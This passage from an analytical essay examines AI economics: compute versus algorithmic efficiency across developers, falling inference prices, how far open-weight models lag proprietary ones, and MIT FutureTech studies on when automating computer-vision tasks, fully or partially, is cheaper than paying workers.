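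Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a correction for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the model term is whatever remains unexplained. Since ten times the compute adds 0.79 to y, an effect of size x is worth 10^(x/0.79) times the compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes it about 60 times as efficient as the small developers in the sample, while DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic are estimated to be around 10 and 9 times as efficient, but these estimates are so imprecise that the true advantage could be zero. Among models from the same developer, the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

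Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. Depending on which models the researchers include, developers' own methods explain 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%. The picture changes when they look separately at the best models and at the smallest ones that pass a modest threshold:

| Contribution to the change in ln(y/(1 − y)) | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
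|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, and its share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. Below the frontier, better methods cut the compute needed to score 15% by a factor of 50, or by a factor of 8,000 if small developers are included. Shared and private methods contributed about equally.

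The frontier result relies on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, so the study uses outside estimates to put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful. Compute would still be the largest factor, and it was also the largest when the researchers left out all models whose compute estimates came from the same source.

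So a small developer can reproduce an older level of performance cheaply, but it probably can't reach the frontier through good methods alone. Some of the efficient small models also depend on large ones, because a developer's "own methods" in this study include distilling larger models.

Some methods help more at larger scale, which makes it harder for small developers to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers and concluded that developers with more compute gain more from the same inventions. They estimate that in training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a decade of better methods may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

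If the small developer in the two-developer example gains only 9% a year from better methods, the rate for changes that help equally at every scale, the gap peaks at 0.50 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.23 after 20 years. The 9% rate is a harsh assumption, since even a $1,000 training run benefits from the switch to Transformers. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap still closes eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether, but that may be little help to a developer that has to wait several decades.

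### Cheaper to use, except at the frontier

Most people and firms only want to use a model, not train one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly using a model gets cheaper. It multiplied prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The token count matters because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use.

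They then estimated how fast the price of a fixed score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Companies that host these models compete with one another and can't charge much more than the cost of the computing. Their falling prices should therefore mostly reflect technology, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves the part due to better methods:

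| Yearly fall in price | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that competition lowered prices by a further factor of about 1.2 a year on the science questions and 2.5 on the mathematics.

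The estimate of about 3-fold a year for better methods is rough, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions. It also applies only to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the same calculation shows no gain on those questions. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. The paper assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of the source it cites gives a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Tadepalli also gives the hardware component as 1.3. With that figure, better methods would account for about 3.5-fold a year.

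While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models became larger and reasoned at greater length. Users with a fixed budget therefore saw slower progress. On the science questions, the best-value models improved roughly half as fast when price was held constant. Holding price constant made much less difference in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as one that cost $1.00 had done three months earlier.

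This weakens a second argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that users will catch up even faster than developers. Under the scaling law, someone who can afford to run a model ten times as large gets the benefit of 100 times the training compute, and the paper assumes that running costs fall by a factor of nine each year. But the calculation covers only models that answer without long reasoning, and long reasoning is a large part of why the best models have been expensive to run.

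### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual test of whether capabilities spread is how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

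The true lag is probably longer than three months. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Open-weight models also do worse on tests that developers can't see in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* puts them 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that they were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability in October 2026.

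A steady lag differs from what the two-developer example predicts, which is that the developers' losses converge while the delay between them grows. I think the main reason is that the companies behind these models don't have fixed budgets.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would cost about $6 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP. That is far more than $1,000, but still cheap for the model's performance. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capability index six and a half months later, with 1/86 of the compute. The estimate excludes any compute used for other models whose output Kimi K2.5 may have learned from.

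Task length, which has no ceiling, shows a similar pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, so the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If that ratio stays constant, the gap in hours will keep growing, from 12-hour tasks against 7-hour ones now to 48 against 28 later. But Mozilla also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, although such short trends often don't last.

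*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the future gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed developers could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

For some dangerous abilities, a lag of a few months offers little protection, because a model can cause harm once it is capable enough, even if better models exist. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

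### Universities

University researchers are more like the developer with a fixed budget. Nur Ahmed and Thompson wrote about industry's growing influence in AI research in a Brookings Institution article that MIT FutureTech lists among its work. Cheaper models help academics who want to use AI more than they help those who want to study the best systems.

Even testing a leading model can be too expensive. *The Price of Progress* reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs thousands of dollars for some models. Another team spent $5,000 to test how well GPT-4 handled long texts, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles. Comparing ten models on several benchmarks multiplies these costs. Private firms now do much of this testing, and they don't publish all of their data.

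Small budgets may also limit what academics can discover. A method whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's seems to, can look unremarkable in a small experiment. A university lab that can't afford larger runs might reasonably abandon it.

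## When is it cheaper to automate a task than to pay a worker?

A firm that wants to save money will replace a worker with AI only if the whole system costs less than the worker, however cheap AI models become. Most studies of AI and jobs leave out this comparison and measure only exposure, meaning how many of a worker's tasks AI could affect. One such study, cited in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of 19%. We can't tell from numbers like these how accurate the AI would have to be, what a firm would pay for it or when anyone would buy it.

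In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and four co-authors estimated how accurate a computer vision system must be for each task, what that system would cost, and whether a firm would save money by building it. They found that the tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of what US businesses pay workers for vision tasks.

### Which tasks, and how accurate?

The researchers searched O*NET by hand for tasks that image recognition could take over, such as checking products for defects or analyzing x-rays. They found 414 in US businesses outside farming. *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs* (Rai, 2024) instead reports about 1,000 tasks in roughly 800 occupations, as does *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026), which Thompson wrote with his colleague Damian Saccocio. The 1,000-task figure does not appear in the paper.

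The 414 tasks exclude some of the largest potential uses of computer vision. The researchers did not count driving or flying, because both require far more than image recognition, so the 23% does not apply to self-driving trucks. They also left out cases where looking adds no effort to the rest of the work, as when a guard searches a prison cell.

To find out how accurate a system would have to be, the researchers asked people familiar with each job for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. About nine people answered for the average task, and the average answer corresponded to 92% accuracy. Asking these people is better than asking AI experts who have never done the work. But few people measure their own mistakes as a percentage, and some respondents may have included mistakes from other parts of the job. For 33 tasks, the researchers found nobody suitable and used the average.

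The answers matter because accuracy is expensive. According to the paper's cost formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many labeled images. Suppose a system needs 10,000 images at 16 cents each, for a total of $1,600. Halving its errors would take 3.2 million images, which would cost about $516,000. The paper also assumes that the firm retrains the system every year with a similar amount of new data, so the five-year bill would approach $3 million.

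Around 40% of the tasks require more than 95% accuracy, but none of the systems the formula is based on was that accurate. The paper is inconsistent about how much this matters. It reports in one place that other formulas make no substantial difference to the results, and in another that they can have "more substantial effects."

### What a vision system costs

The decision to automate comes down to comparing two sums over the five years that a system is expected to last:

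cost = building + data + training + yearly (maintenance + retraining + running)

savings = yearly pay × share of the job × number of workers

The researchers discount later years by 5% a year and assume that computing gets 22% cheaper annually.

The study uses the same engineering costs for every task, $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single case study of a time-series forecasting project that did not involve images, which is weak evidence for the largest fixed cost in the study. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each for half a year, made up 82% of the building cost. If they had cost $16,666 a month each, as the client's own engineers did, the project would have cost about $925,000.

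Computing is a very small part of the cost of automating a task. By the paper's formulas, training on 3.2 million images would cost about $4, and running the system costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. Human workers are competitive in this model because engineers and labeled data are expensive, so cheaper chips alone would change little.

### The bakery and the factory

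The bakery in the paper's example has five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save 6% of $240,000, or $14,400 a year. The table compares this bakery with a hypothetical factory that has 500 workers with the same pay and duties, using the paper's engineering and running costs but leaving out data:

| Over five years | Small bakery | Large factory |
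|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 | 500 |
| Pay saved | $65,000 | $6.5 million |
| Building and maintenance | $2.87 million | $2.87 million |
| Running | $800 | $78,000 |
| Gain or loss | −$2.8 million | +$3.6 million |

The system would cost the bakery 44 times as much as it saved, but it would save the factory more than twice its cost. A business would need about 220 workers to break even, which the researchers call the minimum viable scale. The paper also describes a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers, which costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. With that version, a business would need about 55 workers to break even, still eleven times as many as the bakery has.

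Thompson and Saccocio compare a corner bakery with the Wonder Bread factory, which bakes more than 70 million loaves a year. The savings from automation depend on how much pay the system replaces, so output is an imperfect guide to them. A highly mechanized factory may have few people checking ingredients, and so little pay to replace.

### From one bakery to the whole economy

Few firms have 220 people doing the same job. The researchers had no data on how many workers firms employ in each occupation, so they assumed that each occupation makes up a tenth of the staff at a firm with one site, and less at firms with many. Under that assumption, a single-site firm would need about 2,200 employees to reach the bakers' break-even point. The median US employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no vision task is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably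 automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm the size of Walmart could not profitably automate the last 15%.

Although 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, only 8% include one that is worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in US businesses outside farming, and the part worth automating accounts for about 0.4%. The 23% figure is the ratio of those two amounts, so it is a share of pay for vision tasks, not of all jobs or wages.

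The researchers also calculated the result under more favorable conditions:

| Scenario | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the work it replaces | 30% |
| The most favorable change to any one cost assumption | 33% |
| Bare-bones system | 49% |
| One system for each task serves the whole US economy | 88% |

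The doubtful figure for engineering costs has a limited effect on the result. Cutting it by 80% would raise the result to 33% at most, because so much of the work is spread over small firms and small parts of jobs. Even a $1,000 system would be too expensive for some tasks.

The attempt to check the model against real outcomes is less convincing. Together, the researchers' measures of exposure and cost explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations from 2010 to 2020, compared with 10.7% for the best older measure. A survey they cite found that fewer than 6% of firms used any AI-related technology, so computer vision can't have caused much unemployment in that decade. The measures probably identify occupations that were at risk for other reasons.

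### Last-mile costs

The paper assumes that firms start from an existing general vision model, so the expense comes from fitting it to a particular firm's task, data and quality standard. In the Brookings article, Martin Fleming, Wensu Li and Thompson call this the last-mile problem, by analogy with utilities, which must invest heavily before they can serve customers.

One of the group's case studies involved a maker of industrial parts. Customers sent in photographs of broken parts, and the firm wanted a system to identify the right replacements. A general model had presumably never seen most of these parts, because the designs belonged to the firm, so someone had to collect and label pictures of them, train the model and keep it up to date as products changed.

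This example also shows how better general models could reduce the problem. If a model can compare a customer's photograph with catalog pictures supplied with it, the manufacturer doesn't have to train a model. It would still have to prepare the catalog, connect the model to its ordering system and measure how often the model is wrong. Svanberg and colleagues doubted in 2024 that general models would replace specialized ones, partly because firms keep their data private and partly because they expected progress to slow as training costs rose. The first reason still holds, but developers kept paying for larger training runs, which undercuts the second.

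The same economics applied to earlier software. Brookings cites a finding that 250 firms accounted for 85% of US private spending on software developed in-house from 2009 to 2018. Smaller firms mostly bought finished products, whose makers could spread the cost over many customers.

### Cheaper systems and shared systems

AI could follow the same path if a supplier built one system and sold its use to many firms, an arrangement the researchers call AI-as-a-service. A small clinic can't justify its own system for reading scans, but a supplier serving thousands of clinics might. The 88% in the table is for the extreme case, in which one system does every instance of a task in the country. Most of the gain would come even if each system served only one industry.

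Svanberg and colleagues give three reasons to expect much less than that in the near future. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may be no good at finding cancer in ultrasound images, even though O*NET treats both as one task. The firms with the best training data may not want to share it with a supplier. Customers are also expensive to win, and one estimate they cite is that attempts to sell software to large companies succeed as little as 20% of the time. In their simulations, shared systems would take over much of the exposed work within a decade if their scale grew by 20% a year, but would need several decades if it grew by 5%. These growth rates are assumptions, so the simulations don't show which is more likely. If shared systems do take over, Brookings warns, some markets may have room for only one supplier, which would face little competition on price.

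Alternatively, each firm's own system could become cheaper. Because the savings from automation vary widely between firms, costs have to fall by a constant percentage each year just to add a roughly constant amount of automation. If costs fell by half every year, half of vision tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

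The overall cost can't fall that fast unless engineering and data get cheaper too. The paper mentions better developer tools as one possible source of savings. AI has become much better at writing code since 2024, so the $1.8 million for engineering may be the most outdated number in the study. But even in the bare-bones version, with two engineers and free data, half of the exposed pay would still go to human workers.

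### Why large firms automate first

The group has since built these fixed costs into a general economic theory in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026). "There's a substantial training cost for AI that doesn't rise with scale," Danial Lashkari said in MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment*. Economists have usually left such costs out, assuming that a firm compares a machine with a worker on the cost of each additional unit of work. On that comparison, a vision system that runs for 40 cents an hour would immediately be cheaper in every bakery than a baker who costs $24 an hour.

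The basic idea fits in one line. Suppose a firm needs q hours of some task each year. Workers cost w per hour, the AI system costs c per hour to run, and building and maintaining it costs F per year. The firm saves money by automating if:

q > F/(w − c)

For the bakers, F is about $631,000 a year with engineering costs spread over five years. Dividing by $23.60 gives 26,700 hours. A baker spends about 120 hours a year checking ingredients, so the threshold is again a little over 220 bakers. Halving the running cost would lower that threshold by less than 1%, while halving the fixed cost would cut it in half.

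Large firms automate first because they do more of the same task, even if their workers and machines are the same as other firms'. As fixed costs fall, automation becomes worthwhile at smaller volumes, and smaller firms follow. The researchers estimate that scale accounts for about 63% of the variation across tasks in AI's advantage over workers, and that differences in the cost per unit of work account for the rest.

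To put numbers into their economic model, the researchers experimentally retrained vision models and measured how accuracy improved with the amount of computing used. According to an earlier draft, *AI and Scale* (Li, Qiu and Thompson, 2025), they used a language model to judge how complex each task was and how many errors it could tolerate. In the 2024 study, the researchers had estimated complexity themselves and surveyed workers about errors. Using a language model makes it easier to cover every vision task, but its guess about acceptable errors is weaker evidence than an answer from someone who does the job. The researchers then adjusted the economic model to match how many US firms used computer vision in 2023, and projected adoption from the falling price of computing.

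The model projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of all employees, will have automated vision tasks by 2035. The 23% in the 2024 study was a share of pay, so the match is a coincidence. Most employees of the firms that automate will be doing other things, so the 60% is not the share of work that AI will do. Scale matters strongly in the model, and the average firm that automates has about five times as many employees as the average firm that doesn't.

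The projected pace depends on how much fixed costs fall as computing gets cheaper. In the 2024 study, cheaper computing would hardly have reduced them, because almost all of the money went to engineers and data. Fitting the model to actual adoption in 2023 helps get the starting point right, but not the pace. If engineers' pay still makes up most of the cost, the projected date of 2035 is too early.

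The earlier draft also projected that computer vision would raise US output by about 7% by 2075, or 0.13% a year. That is large given that, in the 2024 study, the technology could take over tasks worth only 1.6% of pay, so doing them all for free would save employers at most 1.6% of their labor costs. The newer model must therefore include more work suitable for automation, or large gains beyond the pay saved. The estimated share of the variation in AI's advantage due to scale also fell from about three-quarters in the draft to 63% in the current version.

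In the model, workers' share of income first falls and then recovers as AI gets cheaper. While many firms are close to the threshold for automating, a small drop in the price of AI leads many of them to switch, and total spending on AI rises relative to wages. Once most of the firms that can benefit have switched, further price drops mainly make their existing systems cheaper, so spending on AI falls relative to wages.

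### Language models, bought by the token

A corner bakery can't afford a custom vision system, but it can pay a few cents to have a language model answer a customer's email. The model's developer has already paid for the training, and the bakery buys only the tokens it uses. In the formula above, F is close to zero, and so is the threshold. This is AI-as-a-service on a scale that the 2024 study considered unlikely for vision.

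Svanberg and colleagues expected language tasks to be somewhat different from vision tasks, because language models carry over to new settings better than vision models and firms often already have the text needed to customize them. But they thought much of the work would still require training on a firm's own products and procedures, and they left open how much. In November 2026, Thompson and Saccocio conceded that a general model sold by the token is "far cheaper to start using" and that the fixed-cost barrier is lower. They argued that cost still matters because firms have to find out where the AI is reliable, review its work and correct it.

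A simple calculation shows how large these costs can be. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, the AI does it for the price of one minute of the worker's time, and two-thirds of the results are usable as they are, which is the rate Thompson and Saccocio report for the best models. A worker reviews every result and redoes the failures from scratch:

| Time spent on review | Average total cost, in minutes of a worker's time |
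|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 26 |
| 15 minutes | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 51 |
| 45 minutes | 66 |

If the review is quick, the firm saves more than half of the cost. If it takes more than 39 minutes, the firm would do better to have the worker do the task from the start. Making the AI free would save only one minute, while raising the success rate to 90% would save 14. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, which favors AI. It also assumes that failed work has no value, which counts against AI because correcting a draft is often faster than starting over.

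So the 2024 study's central claim, that technical ability doesn't settle whether automation pays, also applies to language models, but its prediction about large firms applies less well. Each piece of work has to be reviewed, and the cost per piece is the same for a bakery as for a factory. Large firms still have some advantage because they can spread the cost of testing a model, connecting it to their software or building automatic checks that reduce the need for review over more work. But testing a few hundred results takes only days of work, while the costs in the vision study ran to millions of dollars.

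Large firms still lead in AI adoption. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 30% of US businesses with more than 250 employees report using AI, a much higher share than among all businesses. This is weak evidence that fixed costs are important, because a firm with thousands of employees has many more places where someone might be using AI, and using AI is not the same as replacing workers with it. Another survey, of mostly large firms, found that the share using generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Adoption could hardly have spread so quickly if every firm had needed a custom system like the one in the bakery example.

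Project Iceberg, a separate research project at MIT, estimated that current AI could technically do work worth 11.7% of the US wage bill. This figure measures the overlap between what AI can do and the skills that jobs require, without accounting for cost. It corresponds to the 1.6% of pay that goes to vision tasks in the vision study, of which 23% is worth automating. If the same proportion of Iceberg's total were worth automating, the 11.7% would fall to 2.7%. The true share is probably higher, because firms can buy language models without a large fixed cost, but calculating it requires knowing how much review each task needs.

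## Why might a firm automate only part of a task?

The 2024 vision study assumed that a firm would either replace workers with an equally accurate system or keep the workers. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li and colleagues add a third option, buying a less accurate system and paying a person to do the rest. For example, AI might narrow an X-ray diagnosis to three possible conditions and leave a radiologist to choose among them. The researchers conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice, because the last gains in accuracy cost far more than the first. They also argue, less convincingly, that it will often last rather than lead to full automation.

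### How good a system should a firm buy?

A made-up case shows the trade-off. Suppose a firm pays 100 for the labor a task requires. If people keep a share e of the work, AI that can do the rest costs 0.05/e²:

total cost = 100e + 0.05/e²

| Share left to people | Labor | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no AI) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.2 | 50.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
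| 5% | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 2% | 2 | 125 | 127 |

Reducing the share of work left to people from 20% to 10% saves 10 in wages and adds 3.75 to the cost of the AI. Reducing it from 10% to 5% saves only 5 in wages and adds 15 to the cost of the AI. The firm does best by leaving 10% of the work to people. Reducing that share to 2% would cost more than using no AI at all.

Fixed costs, such as engineers' pay, determine whether a firm automates at all. If they came to 90, the cheapest option with AI would cost 105, and the firm would keep its workers. But fixed costs don't change the best share of the task to automate, which depends on the rising price of accuracy.

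The equation in the paper has the same structure:

cost with AI = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a, Y)

W is what the firm now pays workers for the task, and δ is the share of the task that depends on sight. An AI system with accuracy a saves a share r(a) of the visual work, and κ is the cost of building that system and using it for Y decisions. The firm finds the accuracy with the lowest total cost and adopts AI if that total is below W.

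### The price of accuracy

To estimate κ, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition network called Swin Transformer, which means they trained a general version further for specific tasks. They varied the number of possible answers from 2 to 500, the number of images per answer from 13 to 1,300, and the size of the network from 7,300 to 88 million parameters. They then fitted a scaling law to the results of these 80 combinations:

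loss = K × (A/D^x + B/T^y + S/M^z + G)

D is the number of images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are fitted constants, most of which depend on the number of possible answers. The formula explained 96% of the variation in the results the researchers held back to test it.

Each fraction shrinks more and more slowly as its input grows, so accuracy becomes steadily more expensive. The paper compares two sizes of system, and its default prices imply these costs:

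| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Cost of data | $155,000 | $619,000 |
| Cost of training | $192,000 | $19 million |
| Work saved with 2 possible answers | 80% | 91% |
| Work saved with 500 possible answers | 35% | 75% |

The larger system costs 57 times as much as the smaller one, not counting engineers. It saves only 11 percentage points more of the work on a simple task, but 40 points more on a complex one. These percentages use perfect accuracy as the standard, which few employers demand. By the paper's conversion formula, the smaller system would be right about 99% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so many firms could already use it without human workers.

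The training prices are doubtful. In the 2024 study, training on 3.2 million images cost about $4. The new formula adds 1,000 trial runs, which is reasonable, but it also assumes that every parameter is applied to each of the 65,536 pixels in a picture. Image networks process pixels in groups, so this is probably a large overestimate. The paper also lists the chip's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, whereas the 2024 study used 4 trillion a second. At the faster speed, training the larger system would cost about $118,000 for each kind of decision, so a task would need about 160 kinds of decisions to reach $19 million. It is unclear which speed the main results use, but if they overstate the price of accuracy, they also overstate how often a firm should automate only part of a task.

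The experiments also used little training data for simple tasks. For tasks with two possible answers, the largest training set had 2,600 images, about a tenth of what the smaller system in the table uses. The fitted G is negative, so with enough images and computing the formula predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible. Li and colleagues present the formula only as a description of the range they studied.

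### From accuracy to saved labor

The researchers also need to know how much work remains for a person when the AI is, say, 90% accurate. They measure this with entropy, the amount of uncertainty someone has to resolve to reach a decision:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each answer, and Σ means the sum over all answers. If a part on a production line is equally likely to be sound or defective, H is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely answers takes three such questions. If 99% of the parts are sound, H is only 0.056, because an inspector who always guesses "sound" will rarely be wrong.

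An AI system's loss measures the uncertainty that remains once it has made its prediction. The share of the visual work it saves is:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has finished, and H_required is the uncertainty left after a competent worker has finished, which is above zero because workers make mistakes too. If the AI is at least as good as the worker, r is 1 and the firm needs no workers for the visual work.

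Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal from 256 equally likely species, which takes eight yes-or-no questions. An AI system that narrows the list to four species leaves two questions. If the zoologist must always be right, the system saves 6/8, or 75%, of the work. If the employer tolerates enough mistakes to reduce the whole task to 7.5 questions, the system saves 6/7.5, or 80%.

This assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty removed. Li and colleagues support the assumption with psychological experiments, starting with two from the early 1950s, in which the time people took to choose rose linearly with entropy. But a linear relationship can include a fixed amount of time that doesn't depend on entropy. If the zoologist needs as long to open and look at each photograph as to answer two questions, the AI cuts the time from ten units to four, saving 60% rather than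 75%. The experiments also mostly measured quick reactions or reading, not careful judgments such as interpreting a difficult scan.

### What the model finds

The researchers applied the model to 420 vision tasks. To learn how accurate workers are, they surveyed 3,778 people about tasks in 263 occupations and got an average of ten answers per task. They recruited the respondents, whom they call experts, online. Each respondent had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation.

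OpenAI's language model GPT-4o broke each task down into separate decisions, and five researchers reviewed its answers. GPT-4o split a truck driver's vehicle inspection into up to 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the oil level and washer fluid are fine. It treated identifying an animal as one decision with up to 500 possible answers. It also estimated how much of each task depends on sight, because a driver inspecting a truck, for example, also listens to the engine. The review missed some oddities. The published breakdown lists only one possible answer for airport screeners who watch for dangerous people, although a decision needs at least two.

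The results depend overwhelmingly on how many users share a system:

| Share of pay for visual work | Each firm builds its own | One system per task for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Saved through full automation | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Saved through partial automation | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Still paid to workers | 89.2% | 0.4% |

When firms build their own systems, about 11% of pay for visual work is worth automating, and more than three-quarters of that saving comes from partial automation. Fewer than one firm in 10,000 automates anything, but those that do are large. Sharing a system within just one industry group raises the proportion of visual-work pay worth automating to 96.7%. Even with one system for the whole economy, the savings are less than 4% of all US pay, because most work doesn't depend on computer vision.

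Partial automation can replace most of the labor. Where an industry group shares a system and chooses partial automation, the AI does 93% of the visual work on average. At this scale, AI would take over 24% of airport screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because their decisions have few possible answers. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, and AI would take over less than half of that. Their tasks involve around 250 possible answers, so full automation would cost too much.

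### Why 11% and not 23%?

The new figure of 11% is less than half the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024, even though firms have an additional option. That option affects the result in two ways. It makes AI worthwhile for some firms that could not afford full automation, but a task that is 90% automated counts only as 90%. Most of the difference probably comes from stricter assumptions:

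| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Labor the AI can save | The whole task | Only the visual part |
| Standard for full automation | Worst error rate a qualified worker could have | Typical error rate of current workers |
| Models | One per task | One for each kind of decision |
| Engineering over five years | $2.87 million | $3.49 million |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |

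In the earlier bakery example, a firm needed about 220 bakers to justify a system that checks ingredients. If 80% of the checking is visual and wages stay the same, the new engineering costs raise this to about 330 bakers, excluding data and computing costs. The new study uses 2024 wages, which are higher than the 2022 wages in the old study and offset some of the increase.

Splitting a task into several decisions also makes accuracy more expensive. If a driver is allowed to get 5% of vehicle inspections wrong and each inspection has 20 checks, the AI can get only 0.25% of the checks wrong. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues used retraining every two months as their high-cost case, which was an extreme assumption at the time.

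For a system serving the whole economy, the new estimate is 99.6%, compared with 88% in the old one. Part of the reason may be that the new scaling law needs less data for high accuracy. In the 2024 formula, halving the error rate took about 320 times as many images. In the new one, for a task with 500 possible answers, five times as many images halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data. The two measures of error differ, but the gap is large. The 11% and the 23% are therefore best read as two rough estimates based on different assumptions, not as evidence that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

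### Will partial automation last?

Martin Fleming, one of the paper's authors, said in Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks" and that full automation is limited to relatively few. The results only partly support this. At the firm level, partial automation is more common than full automation, but no automation is far more common than either. When one system serves the whole economy, partial automation almost disappears.

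General-purpose models resemble that second case because they have many users. In Li and colleagues' analysis, firms start with a general-purpose model, which the researchers accept will be good enough for some tasks without further training. They argue that many other tasks need more accuracy, so a firm still has to pay for data and fine-tuning. But the largest network they tested had only 88 million parameters, and they concede in a footnote that very large models would easily achieve full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity.

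Only costs that rise with accuracy, such as collecting more examples of rare defects, give a firm a reason to automate just part of a task. Last-mile costs, which Brookings expects to persist even with ready-made models, don't always rise this way. Connecting a model to a firm's software costs about the same whether the model is 90% or 99% accurate, so this expense can stop a firm from automating but gives it little reason to stop partway.

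The measure of saved labor is also hard to apply to language models because it requires a list of possible answers. A vision model can choose from a list of species, but two good replies to a customer's email may have hardly a word in common. The general idea that a person might finish what AI has started still applies, but the percentages for vision don't.

Falling AI prices also weaken the case for lasting partial automation, but the human share of the work falls more slowly than the price. In the made-up example, the best share to leave to people is proportional to the cube root of the price of AI. If the price halves every year, it falls about a thousandfold in a decade, and the human share shrinks from 10% to 1%. Automation is then still partial, but people do very little of the work. If the price falls by 10% a year, people still do about 5% of the work after 20 years.

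The slower case is possible because data and staff may not get cheaper as fast as computing. In the new vision model, eight people label each image, and the labeling cost is based on the wages of workers who do the task. That cost would fall faster if AI could do more of the labeling.

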